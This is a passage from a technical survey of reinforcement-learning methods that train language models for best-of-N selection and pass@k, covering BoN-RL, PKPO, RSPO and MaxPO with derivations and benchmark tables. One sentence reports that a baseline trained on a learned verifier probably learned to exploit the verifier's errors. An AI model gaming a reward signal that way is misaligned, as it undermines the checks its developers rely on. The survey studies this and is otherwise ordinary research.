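The most direct method treats the selected response as the output of a new policy and trains the model so that this policy does well. Chow and colleagues presented this approach at ICLR 2025, with versions for supervised fine-tuning and RL. On competition mathematics, their RL method raised the best-of-32 accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model from 26.8% to 30.8%. How much a model gains, and on which measure, depends heavily on the selector used in training.

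Fine-tuning directly through the best-of-N step draws N samples at every training step, so it takes more compute than InfAlign, which sets its modified reward before training starts. However, training can use one score to select the response and another to grade it, so the model can learn to work with a selector that makes mistakes.

### A smooth substitute for picking the maximum

Gradient training requires information about how the output changes when the weights change slightly. Picking a maximum doesn't provide this, because a slight change usually leaves the winner the same until, at some point, the winner suddenly switches. Smooth versions of the maximum exist, but Chow and colleagues avoid them because they add approximation error and a lot of computation.

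The way around this is to differentiate the probability of each output instead of the output itself. Chow and colleagues approximate the best-of-N policy by

π_bon(y) ≈ π(y) · exp(λ_N · Q(y)) / Z,

where Q(y) is the share of the model's own responses that y matches or beats, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of an RLHF optimum, with the current model as the reference policy, Q as the reward and 1/λ_N as β. The formula comes from the paper that introduced BoNBoN, the distillation method.

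The constant λ_N makes the substitute diverge from the model exactly as far as best-of-N does. It solves

((λ − 1)e^λ + 1)/(e^λ − 1) − ln((e^λ − 1)/λ) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The form above corrects the equation printed in the paper, which has the exponents in the wrong places. The corrected form gives λ = 4.92 for N = 4 and λ = 33.0 for N = 32.

The substitute approximates the exact density roughly for small N and very well for large N. With best-of-4, it gives the top-ranked responses 4.95 times the model's density, while the exact factor is 4. With best-of-32, it stays within about 3% of the exact density over the top tenth of ranks, which contains 97% of the selected responses.

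### BoN-SFT: imitating expert answers

BoN-SFT is the supervised method. It maximizes the log-probability that best-of-N returns the expert's answer, which under the substitute is log π(y) + λ_N · Q(y) − log Z. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a prompt with an expert answer, draw N responses from the model, and let the verifier pick the best one.
2. Make the expert answer more likely and the selected response less likely.
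3. Raise the expert answer's win rate over the model's responses, and lower the selected response's win rate.

The third step raises the expert answer's win rate by making the model produce more responses that lose to it. But the two changes largely cancel, leaving a net effect only on responses that score between the expert answer and the selected response. Training makes these more likely if the expert answer scores higher, and less likely if it scores lower. Either way, the score of the selected response moves toward the expert's.

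The average update becomes zero once the best-of-N output has the same distribution as the expert answers. With ordinary cross-entropy, it becomes zero only when a single sample has that distribution.

In practice, the method replaces each win or loss in Q with a sigmoid of the score difference, which may blur the ranking more than intended. The verifier in the experiments predicts the probability that an answer is correct. If those probabilities are used directly as scores, the softened win rate can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

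### BoN-RL: maximizing reward after selection

BoN-RL needs no expert answers. It maximizes the average true reward R of the response that the verifier selects.

Let y be the selected response, R(y) its reward, and b the average reward of selected responses to that prompt. The update has two parts. The first raises the log-probability of y in proportion to R(y) − b, as in an ordinary policy gradient. The second makes responses that would have been selected over y less likely when R(y) is above b, since they would have displaced a good answer, and more likely when R(y) is below b. The factor λ_N scales this second part, giving it more weight when N is large.

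Fine-tuning through the best-of-N step requires many samples. With 2,500 steps, 32 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, a run generates about 2.6 million responses, while standard RL with one response per prompt generates 80,000. To reduce the computation, Chow and colleagues suggest using a second model, trained by best-of-N distillation, to generate the "selected" responses one at a time.

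### Exact weights for right-or-wrong rewards

When the reward is 1 or 0 and the selector knows it, no approximation is necessary. Let p be the probability that a single response is wrong. The best-of-N policy is then exactly

- π(y) · p^(N−1) for a wrong response, which wins only if all the others are wrong too, and
- π(y) · (1 − p^N)/(1 − p) for a right one.

Success after selection is then simply pass@N. With s = 1 − p for the success probability of one sample, the gradient given earlier becomes

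N · p^(N−1) · ∇s.

Chow and colleagues give two ways to estimate this gradient from selected responses. The positive-only version, BoN-RLB(P), uses only correct responses and weights them by N · p^(N−1) · (1 − p)/(1 − p^N). The two-sided version, BoN-RLB, weights correct responses by g⁺ = N · p^(N−1)/(1 − p^N) and incorrect ones by g⁻ = N · p/(1 − p).

We can check both by hand. If we count wrong responses as zero, the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's responses is ∇s. If we count right responses as zero instead, the average is −∇s, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong response add up to one. Selection multiplies the first average by (1 − p^N)/(1 − p) and the second by p^(N−1).

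1. For the positive-only version, the weight times (1 − p^N)/(1 − p) is N · p^(N−1), as required.
2. For the two-sided version, the right responses contribute N · p^(N−1)/(1 − p) and the wrong ones contribute −N · p^N/(1 − p).
3. Their sum is N · p^(N−1) · (1 − p)/(1 − p), which is again N · p^(N−1).

The table gives the values for a hard and an easy prompt with N = 32.

| | Hard prompt, p = 0.9 | Easy prompt, p = 0.1 |
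|---|---|---|
| Success after selection | 96.6% | almost exactly 100% |
| Exact multiplier, N · p^(N−1) | 1.22 | 3.2 × 10^−30 |
| Positive-only weight | 0.126 | 2.9 × 10^−30 |
| Two-sided weight, right response | 1.26 | 3.2 × 10^−30 |
| Two-sided weight, wrong response | 288 | 3.6 |

The easy prompt has almost no influence on training, because its weight of 3.6 for wrong responses applies only when all 32 samples are wrong, which rarely happens.

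### Does the method push wrong answers down?

The two-sided formula is correct only if the failure term is added. Adding it makes the selected wrong answers more likely, which partly cancels the excessive weight on right answers. On the hard prompt, right answers contribute 12.2 and wrong ones −11.0, which leaves the required 1.22.

That doesn't fit the paper's explanation of why the method encourages exploration. Chow and colleagues say that the weights aggressively move probability away from incorrect responses, so the model tries other solutions. Their pseudocode does this by subtracting the failure term, which contradicts their lemma. With the minus sign, the multiplier becomes N · p^(N−1) · (1 + p)/(1 − p). The update still improves the success rate on each prompt, but its multiplier is 19 times the exact one at p = 0.9 and only 1.2 times at p = 0.1. Hard prompts therefore get far more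 weight than they should under the objective.

Weighting each selected wrong response by −N and each selected right one by zero makes wrong answers less likely and still gives the exact gradient, N · p^(N−1) · ∇s. Any weighted average of this estimator and the positive-only one is also correct.

Even with the correct sign, the two-sided version is noisy. On the hard prompt, all 32 samples are wrong only 3.4% of the time, but the update then has a weight of 288. With N = 16, this happens 18.5% of the time and the weight is 144. The experiments clip p to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the weights finite.

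The pseudocode also estimates p from the same N samples that it trains on. If a model fails 99% of the time and one of its 32 samples is correct, the estimate of p is 31/32, and the positive-only weight is 0.59 instead of 0.85. Unbiased pass@k estimators avoid this error.

The sign problem affects only BoN-RLB. The best results in the paper come from BoN-RL and the positive-only version.

### Results on Gemma 2B and 9B

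Chow and colleagues trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model family. For mathematics, they trained on 12,000 MATH problems and tested on 500. The verifier was a separate Gemma 2B model, trained on solutions by the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems written to test Codex.

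BoN-RL has two forms. BoN-RL-V uses the learned verifier to select the response, and BoN-RL-S uses the true reward. Both use the true reward to grade the selected response.

| Gemma 2B | Before training | After selection-aware training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% | BoN-RL-V |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% | BoN-RL-S |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% | BoN-RLB(P) |
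| MATH, one sample | 22% | 26% | BoN-RL-V |

Standard RL on the true reward lowered HumanEval pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8% and slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH. This agrees with the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found, though here it appears with far fewer samples. The HumanEval changes are small, however. Out of 164 problems, the drop is three and the gain from selection-aware training is nine.

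Supervised training on Gemini's correct solutions made Gemma 2B clearly worse. BoN-SFT did better, with the best results from training at N = 32. But Chow and colleagues turned to RL for substantial gains over the original model.

The 9B model showed the same pattern when trained with N = 8. BoN-RL-V achieved the highest best-of-N accuracy, and BoN-RL-S the highest pass@N. The gains also carried over to two other mathematics benchmarks, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey.

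A less prominent result weakens the case. When Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with N = 16 instead of 32, pass@32 on MATH was 58% for BoN-RL-S and 60% for both right-or-wrong versions. All three beat STaR, a simpler method that imitates the model's own correct answers and scored 55%, but none improved on the untrained model, which scored 60.0%. It is unclear why doubling N in training raises BoN-RL-S from 58% to 67%. The right-or-wrong versions did worse than BoN-RL-S at N = 32, which the paper attributes to instability.

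The policies specialized for best-of-4 in the rank example also beat the reference policy on one sample, so the improvement on a single sample is not very surprising. It is harder to explain why BoN-RL-V trained with N = 32 beat the same method with N = 4, 8 or 16 at every number of test samples, including one. Chow and colleagues suggest that a larger N lets the model explore more during training. But a run with N = 32 also generates eight times as many responses as a run with N = 4, and the extra data might help by itself.

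The baselines also don't show how much of the four-point gain comes from anticipating the selection step. RL-V, the standard RL baseline for best-of-N accuracy on the 2B model, got its reward from the verifier and did poorly, probably because it learned to exploit the verifier's errors. BoN-RL-V used the true reward as well as the verifier. A comparison with standard RL on the true reward, using an equal number of samples, would measure that contribution.

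Chow and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on its own samples, 16 per problem. They tried training on the sample the verifier scored highest, on all 16, on a sample weighted by score, and on the majority answer. Each improved best-of-N accuracy, but less than BoN-RL-V did. This makes it unlikely that BoN-RL-V's gain comes merely from imitating good samples, although supervised training on a fixed dataset is weaker than RL in other ways too.

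### Training with the verifier or with the true reward

BoN-RL-V hardly improved pass@N, and BoN-RL-S improved best-of-N accuracy much less than BoN-RL-V did. This is because a best-of-N answer is right only if at least one sample is right and the verifier picks a right one.

Before training, 32 samples included a right answer for 60.0% of the problems (the coverage), but the selected answer was right for only 26.8%. The verifier therefore picked a right answer on about 45% of the problems where one was available. BoN-RL-V makes the model's answers easier for the verifier to judge, and it raised this share to about 51%, if coverage stayed at 60%. BoN-RL-S raised coverage to 67.0%, but the verifier often missed the additional right answers. Best-of-32 accuracy stayed under 30.8%, so the share was below 46%.

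An example shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time, a tempting wrong answer 10% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 70%. The verifier ranks the tempting answer above the right one, and the right one above the rest. Coverage with 32 samples is 99.9%, but best-of-32 returns the right answer only 3.4% of the time, because the tempting answer appears in nearly every set of 32 samples. If training cuts the tempting answer to 1% and replaces it with other wrong answers, best-of-32 accuracy rises to 72%, while single-sample accuracy and coverage stay the same.

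BoN-RL-S provides almost no training signal for this change, because its selector never picks the tempting answer over a right one and the multiplier for this problem is only 0.03. Standard RL provides none, because it gives every wrong answer the same reward. Only training with the deployed verifier in the loop rewards the change.

A developer should train with the selector that will be used at deployment. For code with a reliable test suite, the selector is the true reward. For mathematics with a learned verifier, the selector is the verifier, and training also needs problems with known answers. A model that has adapted to one verifier's mistakes may lose the benefit when the developer replaces that verifier.

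### Temperature and the number of samples

The same division appears without any training. Chow and colleagues varied the sampling temperature T and the number of samples N for both Gemma models on MATH.

With a perfect selector, more samples always helped, and the best temperature rose with N. The curve at each temperature closely followed

pass@N ≈ exp(a · N^b),

where a and b depend on the temperature. Both are negative, since coverage stays below 1 and rises with N. The fit had an R² of 0.998 for the 2B model and 0.986 for the 9B model. As an illustration, a curve through the 2B model's 22% with one sample and 60% with 32 would reach about 72% with 128.

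With the learned verifier, lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy. Accuracy kept rising with N at very low temperatures, but at high temperatures it eventually fell, since more random samples give the verifier more chances to pick a bad one. This decline was milder for the 9B model with its 9B verifier, and it does not always begin at small N. In the fine-tuning experiments, the 2B model before fine-tuning still improved at T = 1, from 22% with one sample to 26.8% with 32.

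Chow and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the best N for each temperature. Using its predictions lowered accuracy by less than 0.001. Tuning N and temperature takes far less compute than fine-tuning, so a developer should do it first. It doesn't replace training, though, since BoN-RL-V, trained at T = 1, beat the model without this training at T = 0.1, 1 and 1.5. A stricter test would let each model use its own best temperature.

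### How serious are the objections?

Balashankar and colleagues object that the study by Chow and colleagues lacks a KL penalty and deals mainly with right-or-wrong rewards. The objective as written does lack the penalty, but Chow and colleagues' implementation adds one, with a coefficient that falls from 1.0 to 0.075 during training.

Unlike the penalty in InfAlign, however, this one ties the model to an anchor that is a moving average of the model, with a rate of 0.01. If the anchor moves 1% of the way toward the model at each step, it trails by roughly 100 of the 2,500 steps. That limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from where it started. The objection therefore still matters for a general assistant, which must keep its other abilities. The tests cover only mathematics and code, so they can't show whether the model lost any. The objection matters much less for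 a model that only has to solve problems with checkable answers.

The appendix outlines a version with a fixed reference policy, in which the penalty applies to the selected output. Chow and colleagues note that they can't guarantee this version has a unique solution.

In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) object that the method uses a variational approximation of the selection step instead of optimizing the policy exactly. The objection applies to BoN-SFT and BoN-RL, but not to the right-or-wrong versions, whose weights are exact apart from the sign error and the estimate of p.

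For BoN-RL the error is small when N is large. The selected responses come from real best-of-N sampling, so the only approximation is λ_N. In the exact density, λ_N is replaced by (N − 1)/C(y), where C(y) is the selected response's rank. This term averages exactly N, whereas λ_N is 33.0 when N = 32 and 4.92 when N = 4.

BoN-SFT is more exposed to the approximation's error because an expert answer can rank low. At rank 0.1 with N = 32, the exact factor is 310, but the approximation still gives 33.0. Although wrong there, the approximation also prevents a few low-ranked answers from dominating training.

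Ties cause a further error. The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score, but BoN-RL-S selects with a reward of 1 or 0, so responses often tie. For p = 0.9 and N = 32, the substitute predicts 75% success after selection instead of 96.6%. On each prompt, the resulting update still has the same direction as the exact one. Its size is between 0.6 and 1.3 times the correct size for p of 0.5 or more, and for smaller p the exact update is negligible. The error distorts how much each prompt counts, but it is unlikely to determine whether the method works.

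Ousherovitch and Tewari's alternative is not exact for graded rewards either. It multiplies each response's advantage by N · P^(N−1), where P is the probability that a sample scores lower, and ignores how changes to other responses affect the winner. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the learning signal. For right-or-wrong rewards, their factor is the same N · p^(N−1) as above. Their method uses one reward both to select and to grade, so it has no version like BoN-RL-V, where the verifier selects and the true reward grades.

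## How does reinforcement learning maximize the best result among k samples?

Reinforcement learning can maximize pass@k directly by rewarding each sample for what it adds to its group. A correct answer then gets a large reward if all the other samples are wrong and no reward if another sample is also correct. In the main experiments on mathematics and code, training for eight samples raised pass@8 by 4 to 10 points compared with standard RL and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. It did not help on problems that the model almost never solves.

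Unlike the supervised coverage loss described earlier, these methods need only a reward for each sample.

### From the group maximum to the pass@k gradient

The simplest method treats k samples as a single action. The model draws k responses to a prompt, and every one of them gets the highest reward in the group. The update is

max(r₁, …, r_k) · Σ ∇log π(y_i), summed over the k responses.

On average, this equals the gradient of max@k, but it is very noisy. Let p again be the probability that one sample is correct, and suppose p = 0.3 and k = 8. A correct response always gets a reward of 1. A wrong response also gets a reward of 1 if at least one of the other seven is correct, which happens 92% of the time. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this hitchhiking. The undeserved credit cancels out over many groups, but a training step uses only a few groups per prompt.

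For right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient needs no groups. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the factor from earlier sections:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

The factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) is the derivative of pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p. A correct sample changes the group's result only if the other k − 1 samples are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). This is multiplied by k because any of the k samples can be the one that changes the result.

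It is therefore enough to reward a correct sample only when no other sample in its group is correct. This also reduces noise. For a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, with probability p = 0.3 of a correct answer and k = 8 samples per group, the group-maximum update has 17 times the variance of this one.

But this version often gives no update. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points this out for a method by Tang and colleagues that subtracts the best reward among the other samples. With right-or-wrong rewards, the method updates the model only when exactly one of the k samples is correct. For k = 8, this happens in about 20% of groups if each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, and in about 3% if the chance is 50%.

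### Drawing more samples than k

A better approach is to draw n > k samples and average over every group of k. For pass@k, this gives the formula from the first section, 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k), where c is the number of correct samples. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 groups of four, and 15 of them contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786.

The estimate is unbiased because each group of four is itself a set of four independent samples. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists for n < k, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, while the expected value of any function of n right-or-wrong samples is a polynomial of degree at most n.

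Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO) applies the same averaging to the gradient. It converts the n rewards for a prompt into n new rewards and passes them to an ordinary policy gradient algorithm. In the basic version, a correct sample gets a reward of k/n. A wrong sample gets k/n multiplied by the fraction of the possible k-sample groups including it that also contain a correct sample. In the example, correct samples get 0.5 and wrong ones get 0.357.

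Walder and Karkhanis see the reward for wrong samples as an encouragement to explore. It is really the hitchhiking credit again, averaged over all groups, and most of it is noise. The version they prefer subtracts from each group's maximum the maximum that the group would have without the sample in question. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the other samples' maximum doesn't depend on that sample. Wrong samples now get zero, and a correct sample gets

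(k/n) · (n−c choose k−1) / (n−1 choose k−1),

which is 0.286 in the example. The fraction estimates the probability that k − 1 other samples are all wrong.

In the one-parameter model with p = 0.3 and k = 8, averaging over all groups of eight from 16 samples gives about a third of the variance of splitting them into two separate groups. It also gives an update whenever between one and nine of the 16 samples are correct.

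Graded rewards work the same way. Suppose four samples score 1, 2, 5 and 9, and k = 2. Of the six possible pairs, three have a maximum of 9, two have a maximum of 5 and one has a maximum of 2, so the estimate of max@2 is 6.5. PKPO's preferred reward for a sample is the sum of its margins over lower-scoring partners, divided by the total number of pairs. The sample that scores 5 beats one partner by 4 and another by 3, so its reward is 7/6, or about 1.17. The best sample gets about 3.17 and the worst gets zero. An algorithm can sort n samples and compute all their rewards in time proportional to k + n log n, without listing every group.

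A toy experiment shows how k changes what the model should do. The policy draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training adjusts the mean. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. More samples then exceed 1 and earn no reward, but the best of the k is more likely to land just below 1.

### What PKPO achieved

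Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with n = 16 samples per prompt. For mathematics, they used the MATH training and test sets. For code, they trained on MBPP, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward, and tested on HumanEval. Each table cell gives the result of training with k = 1, which is standard RL, and then with k = 8. All figures are averages over three runs.

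| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% → 20.7% | 37.1% → 42.6% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% → 48.6% | 55.4% → 59.0% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7% → 35.8% | 55.1% → 65.6% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 76.8% | 72.8% → 79.3% |

Each pass@k was highest when the training k was closest to it, with one exception that shows how much variance matters. The method of Tang and colleagues trains for k = n = 16, so it should be the best at pass@16, but on HumanEval it brought Gemma to only 66.4%, compared with 71.9% from training with k = 8. An entropy bonus, which rewards more random output, reached 65.3% even after Walder and Karkhanis tuned its strength.

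Differences of about a point in these results mean little. For a given policy, each extra sample must add less to coverage than the one before. Yet on HumanEval, the coverage of Llama after standard RL rose by 0.07 points with the second sample and by 1.77 points with the next two combined. Measurement noise can explain this, since the standard errors are 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The largest gains came on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. Standard RL on Gemma stalled after finding a solution to 12% of the training puzzles, while PKPO with k = 8 found solutions to 84%. On new puzzles, PKPO reached a pass@16 of 44.5% and a pass@1 of 26.7%, compared with 8.2% and 2.0% for standard RL. Llama improved by similar amounts.

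Training for eight samples thus greatly improved the result with one. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration, and the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) may explain how. With k = 8, a puzzle that the model solves 5% of the time has 89 times the weight of one it solves half the time, whereas standard RL weights the two equally. Training therefore shifts early to puzzles the model rarely solves.

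On ordinary tasks, a developer can avoid the loss of pass@1 by changing k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps, then with k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k than one trained with standard RL for every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1. The model finds many ways to solve problems in the first phase and becomes more reliable in the second.

The method also needs more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number needed to learn a good policy for max@k, and it is k times the classic bound.

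### RSPO

RSPO (Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization) has a different starting point, the probability that a given response is the best of k. Zhang and colleagues differentiate this probability to get an estimator that looks unlike PKPO's but is algebraically identical to it for right-or-wrong rewards and, if there are no ties, for graded ones. RSPO's experiments are therefore a second test of the preferred version of PKPO.

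Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics with 16 samples per prompt and k = 1, 2, 4 or 8, and tested it on five benchmarks. RSPO beat the group-maximum method on all of them. The group-maximum method got worse as k rose, as we would expect if hitchhiking is the problem. RSPO tended to do best when k was the same in training and testing. The same patterns appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the results held on two newer benchmarks that could not have been in Qwen2.5's original training data.

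With k fixed at 4, accuracy generally rose as n increased from 4 to 32, and n = 4 always performed worst. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least n = 2k. As in the experiments of Chow and colleagues, part of this improvement may come simply from the additional data.

They also argue that Yue and colleagues found base models overtaking RL-trained models at large k because the RL-trained models were trained for k = 1 and tested at a larger k. That is plausible, but the largest k they trained for was 8, and the base models overtook the RL-trained models at tens or hundreds of samples.

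### Reusing samples from an older policy

PKPO and RSPO assume that the samples come from the current policy. Generating responses is slow, so most RL algorithms use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly older policy. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. For max@k, the correction for a group of k samples is the product of all k ratios.

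*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) replaces this product with an approximation. If each ratio is 1 + δ with a small δ, the product is about 1 plus the sum of the δs. For four samples with ratios of 1.05, the approximation gives 1.2, and the exact product is 1.216. At ratios of 1.2, above which the paper's algorithm ignores further increases, the approximation gives 1.8, and the exact product is 2.07.

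The paper justifies its approximation on the grounds that the exact calculation is exponentially hard, but a simple recursion over the sorted samples can add up the products without exponential work. With the eight samples per problem used in the experiments, there are also at most 70 groups to list. The approximation may still be useful for its lower variance, since products of many ratios fluctuate strongly.

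Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 competitive programming problems from CodeContests, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The table gives max@128, the highest share of tests passed by any of 128 programs, averaged over problems. The "mean-centered" method uses PKPO's basic rewards with GRPO's usual normalization.

| Test set | Before training | PKPO, preferred version | Mean-centered | Off-policy method |
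|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.710 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.718 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.598 | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.616 |
| LiveBench | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.619 | 0.484 | 0.673 | 0.710 |

The off-policy method did significantly better than the next-best trained model on four of the five sets. The best share for a single program also rose, for example from 0.317 to 0.370 on CodeContests. PKPO's preferred version did worse than no training on every set, in sharp contrast to the results of Walder and Karkhanis. One difference is that the test used 128 samples, while training with eight samples per problem can target a k of at most 8.

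The off-policy method improves only slightly on ordinary RL. With the same reuse of samples, ordinary RL reached 0.701 on CodeContests and 0.608 on LiveCodeBench after one pass through the data. The off-policy method reached 0.616 on LiveCodeBench after one pass, but ordinary RL reached 0.627 after four.

Bagirov and colleagues also stress that graded rewards are crucial. In their experiments, GRPO lowered pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2% when it rewarded only programs that passed every test, but raised it to 25.7% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Chow and colleagues' HumanEval results show, however, that right-or-wrong rewards can work for code. A drawback of graded rewards is that max@k gives most of the credit to a program that passes nine tests out of ten, even though that program still fails.

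### A zero-mean estimator

In PKPO's preferred version, no sample gets a negative reward, because adding a sample to a group can't lower the group's maximum. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) argues that this is a flaw. In policy gradient methods, the advantage is the number that multiplies a sample's gradient, and it should average zero. If it is positive on average, each update raises the probability of whatever the model happened to sample. These effects cancel over many batches but add noise to each one.

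For each sample in a batch of n, MaxPO takes the average maximum reward over all groups of k samples that contain it and subtracts the average maximum over all groups of k that don't. This difference, multiplied by k/n, is the sample's advantage. The advantages in a batch always add up to zero, and the gradient is still correct on average. The method needs k to be at most n − 1, since otherwise no group could leave the sample out.

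The table shows the rewards for the earlier example with four samples and k = 2.

| Score of the sample | PKPO, basic version | PKPO, preferred version | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 0 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 | −1.17 |
| 5 | 3.17 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 3.17 | 2.50 |

MaxPO gives the second-best sample a slightly negative reward. Pairs that include it have an average maximum of 6.33, compared with 6.67 for pairs that don't, because two of the three pairs without it contain the 9.

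Takashiro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with k = 2 and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. MaxPO improved pass@256 over PKPO by 5.2% for Qwen and 2.4% for Llama. By the end of training, an estimate of gradient variance for Llama was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO. GRPO remained competitive when they drew only a few samples. The benefit of MaxPO may be smaller for larger k, because in a simpler test with batches of eight, centering helped less when k was close to the batch size.

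Zhang and colleagues instead consider non-negative rewards an advantage, because pushing down the probability of bad samples can make training unstable. The evidence so far favors centering. In Bagirov and colleagues' coding experiments, the mean-centered method beat PKPO's preferred version on all five sets. Takashiro and colleagues show that, for a single prompt, the mean-centered method's update has the same direction as MaxPO's and differs only in size.

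When training covers many prompts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the pass@k objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, the transformed rewards take only two values, one for correct samples and one for wrong samples. After GRPO's normalization, the result depends only on how many samples are correct, not on what those two values were. If two of eight samples are correct, the correct ones get 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether k is 1 or 4. The division removes the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1), which was supposed to shift weight to hard prompts, and k then matters only because prompts with more than n − k correct samples out of n drop out. Developers using right-or-wrong rewards should therefore leave out this division.

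### Why pass@1 can fall

As an earlier section explained, pass@k and pass@1 can conflict because all prompts share the same weights. Barakat and colleagues give an exact condition for such a conflict. For each prompt x, they define an agreement score a(x), the inner product of that prompt's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. If a(x) is negative, learning to solve x lowers average pass@1. With w(x) = k(1 − p(x))^(k−1), the inner product of the two average gradients is

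⟨∇pass@k, ∇pass@1⟩ = average of w(x) · a(x) over prompts.

A small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1 exactly when this average is negative. Without the weights, the average of a(x) is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which can't be negative. The two objectives therefore conflict only if some prompts have negative a(x) and are hard enough that their weights make the weighted average negative.

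Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, with a success rate per sample of p = 0.6, and 10% are hard, with p = 0.1. A change to the model raises p by 1 point on each easy prompt and lowers it by 2 points on each hard one. Average pass@1 rises by 0.7 points. For pass@4, each change in p is weighted by 4(1 − p)³, which is 0.26 for easy prompts and 2.92 for hard ones, so the same change to the model lowers average pass@4 by about 0.35 points. Training for pass@4 would push the model the other way, and pass@1 would fall. In this example, pass@1 and pass@k conflict from k = 3 onward.

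Barakat and colleagues also prove that if every strongly conflicting prompt is harder than every other prompt, a conflict is certain once k exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as the share of conflicting prompts grows. They acknowledge that the assumption about difficulty may not always hold.

A training step of size η along the pass@k gradient changes pass@1 by η times the inner product of the pass@1 and pass@k gradients, plus a curvature term of order η². If the inner product is negative and η is small enough, the first term dominates and pass@1 falls. This proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't predict the outcome of a whole run.

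To see whether real models meet the condition, they measured the gradients of two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MATH. For the Llama-based model, they kept 86 problems that it solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. The plain average of the scores was positive, but the weighted average was negative. The Qwen-based model gave the same result, with only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones.

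This test makes a conflict easier to find, since it leaves out problems of medium difficulty and uses only the model's final hidden layer. The pass@8 training run described earlier is stronger evidence. Its checkpoints show that pass@8 rose by 1.2 points and pass@1 fell by 0.9 in the first 250 steps. In the next 250, pass@8 rose by only 0.4 points and pass@1 fell by another 1.5. Stopping halfway would have kept about three-quarters of the gain in pass@8, with a little over a third of the drop in pass@1.

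Barakat and colleagues suggest checking the agreement scores of hard prompts before choosing a large k, and capping the weights if those scores are negative. Walder and Karkhanis's schedule, which ends with k = 1, is simpler and has worked in an experiment.

### Problems that the model never solves

Giving hard problems more weight helps only if the model sometimes solves them. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. This training solved no more of them than standard RL. As k rose, both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the average reward fell.

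They give two reasons. The first is that there is nothing to reinforce when all the samples are wrong. Like GRPO, every method in this section then gives an update of zero.

PKPO's basic version gives wrong answers part of the reward, which narrows the gap between right and wrong answers. Not all pass@k training does this. PKPO's preferred version gives wrong answers no reward, and MaxPO doesn't narrow the gap this way either. When exactly one sample in a batch is correct, MaxPO's advantages are k times those of standard RL.

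The ARC-AGI-1 results are consistent with this finding because those puzzles came from an easy subset. Even standard RL solved some of them, so pass@k training had occasional successes to learn from. For problems the model never solves, Qu and colleagues show it the first part of a human-written solution during training and let it continue from there. The model then gets some correct answers, and what it learns carries over to the same problems without the hint. In their tests, this method solved 10% more of the hard problems than standard RL.

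### One policy for each sample

All the methods so far draw their k samples from one policy. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trains k policies together and draws one sample from each. Suppose only one of five approaches solves a puzzle, and the model can't predict which. A single policy that picks an approach at random will try the right one at least once in five samples 67% of the time, while five policies that each use a different approach will always try it.

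Storing five full models would take a lot of memory, so the policies share one frozen language model. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared ones. The adapters specialize without a separate reward for differing, because each gains little reward from solving problems that the others already solve.

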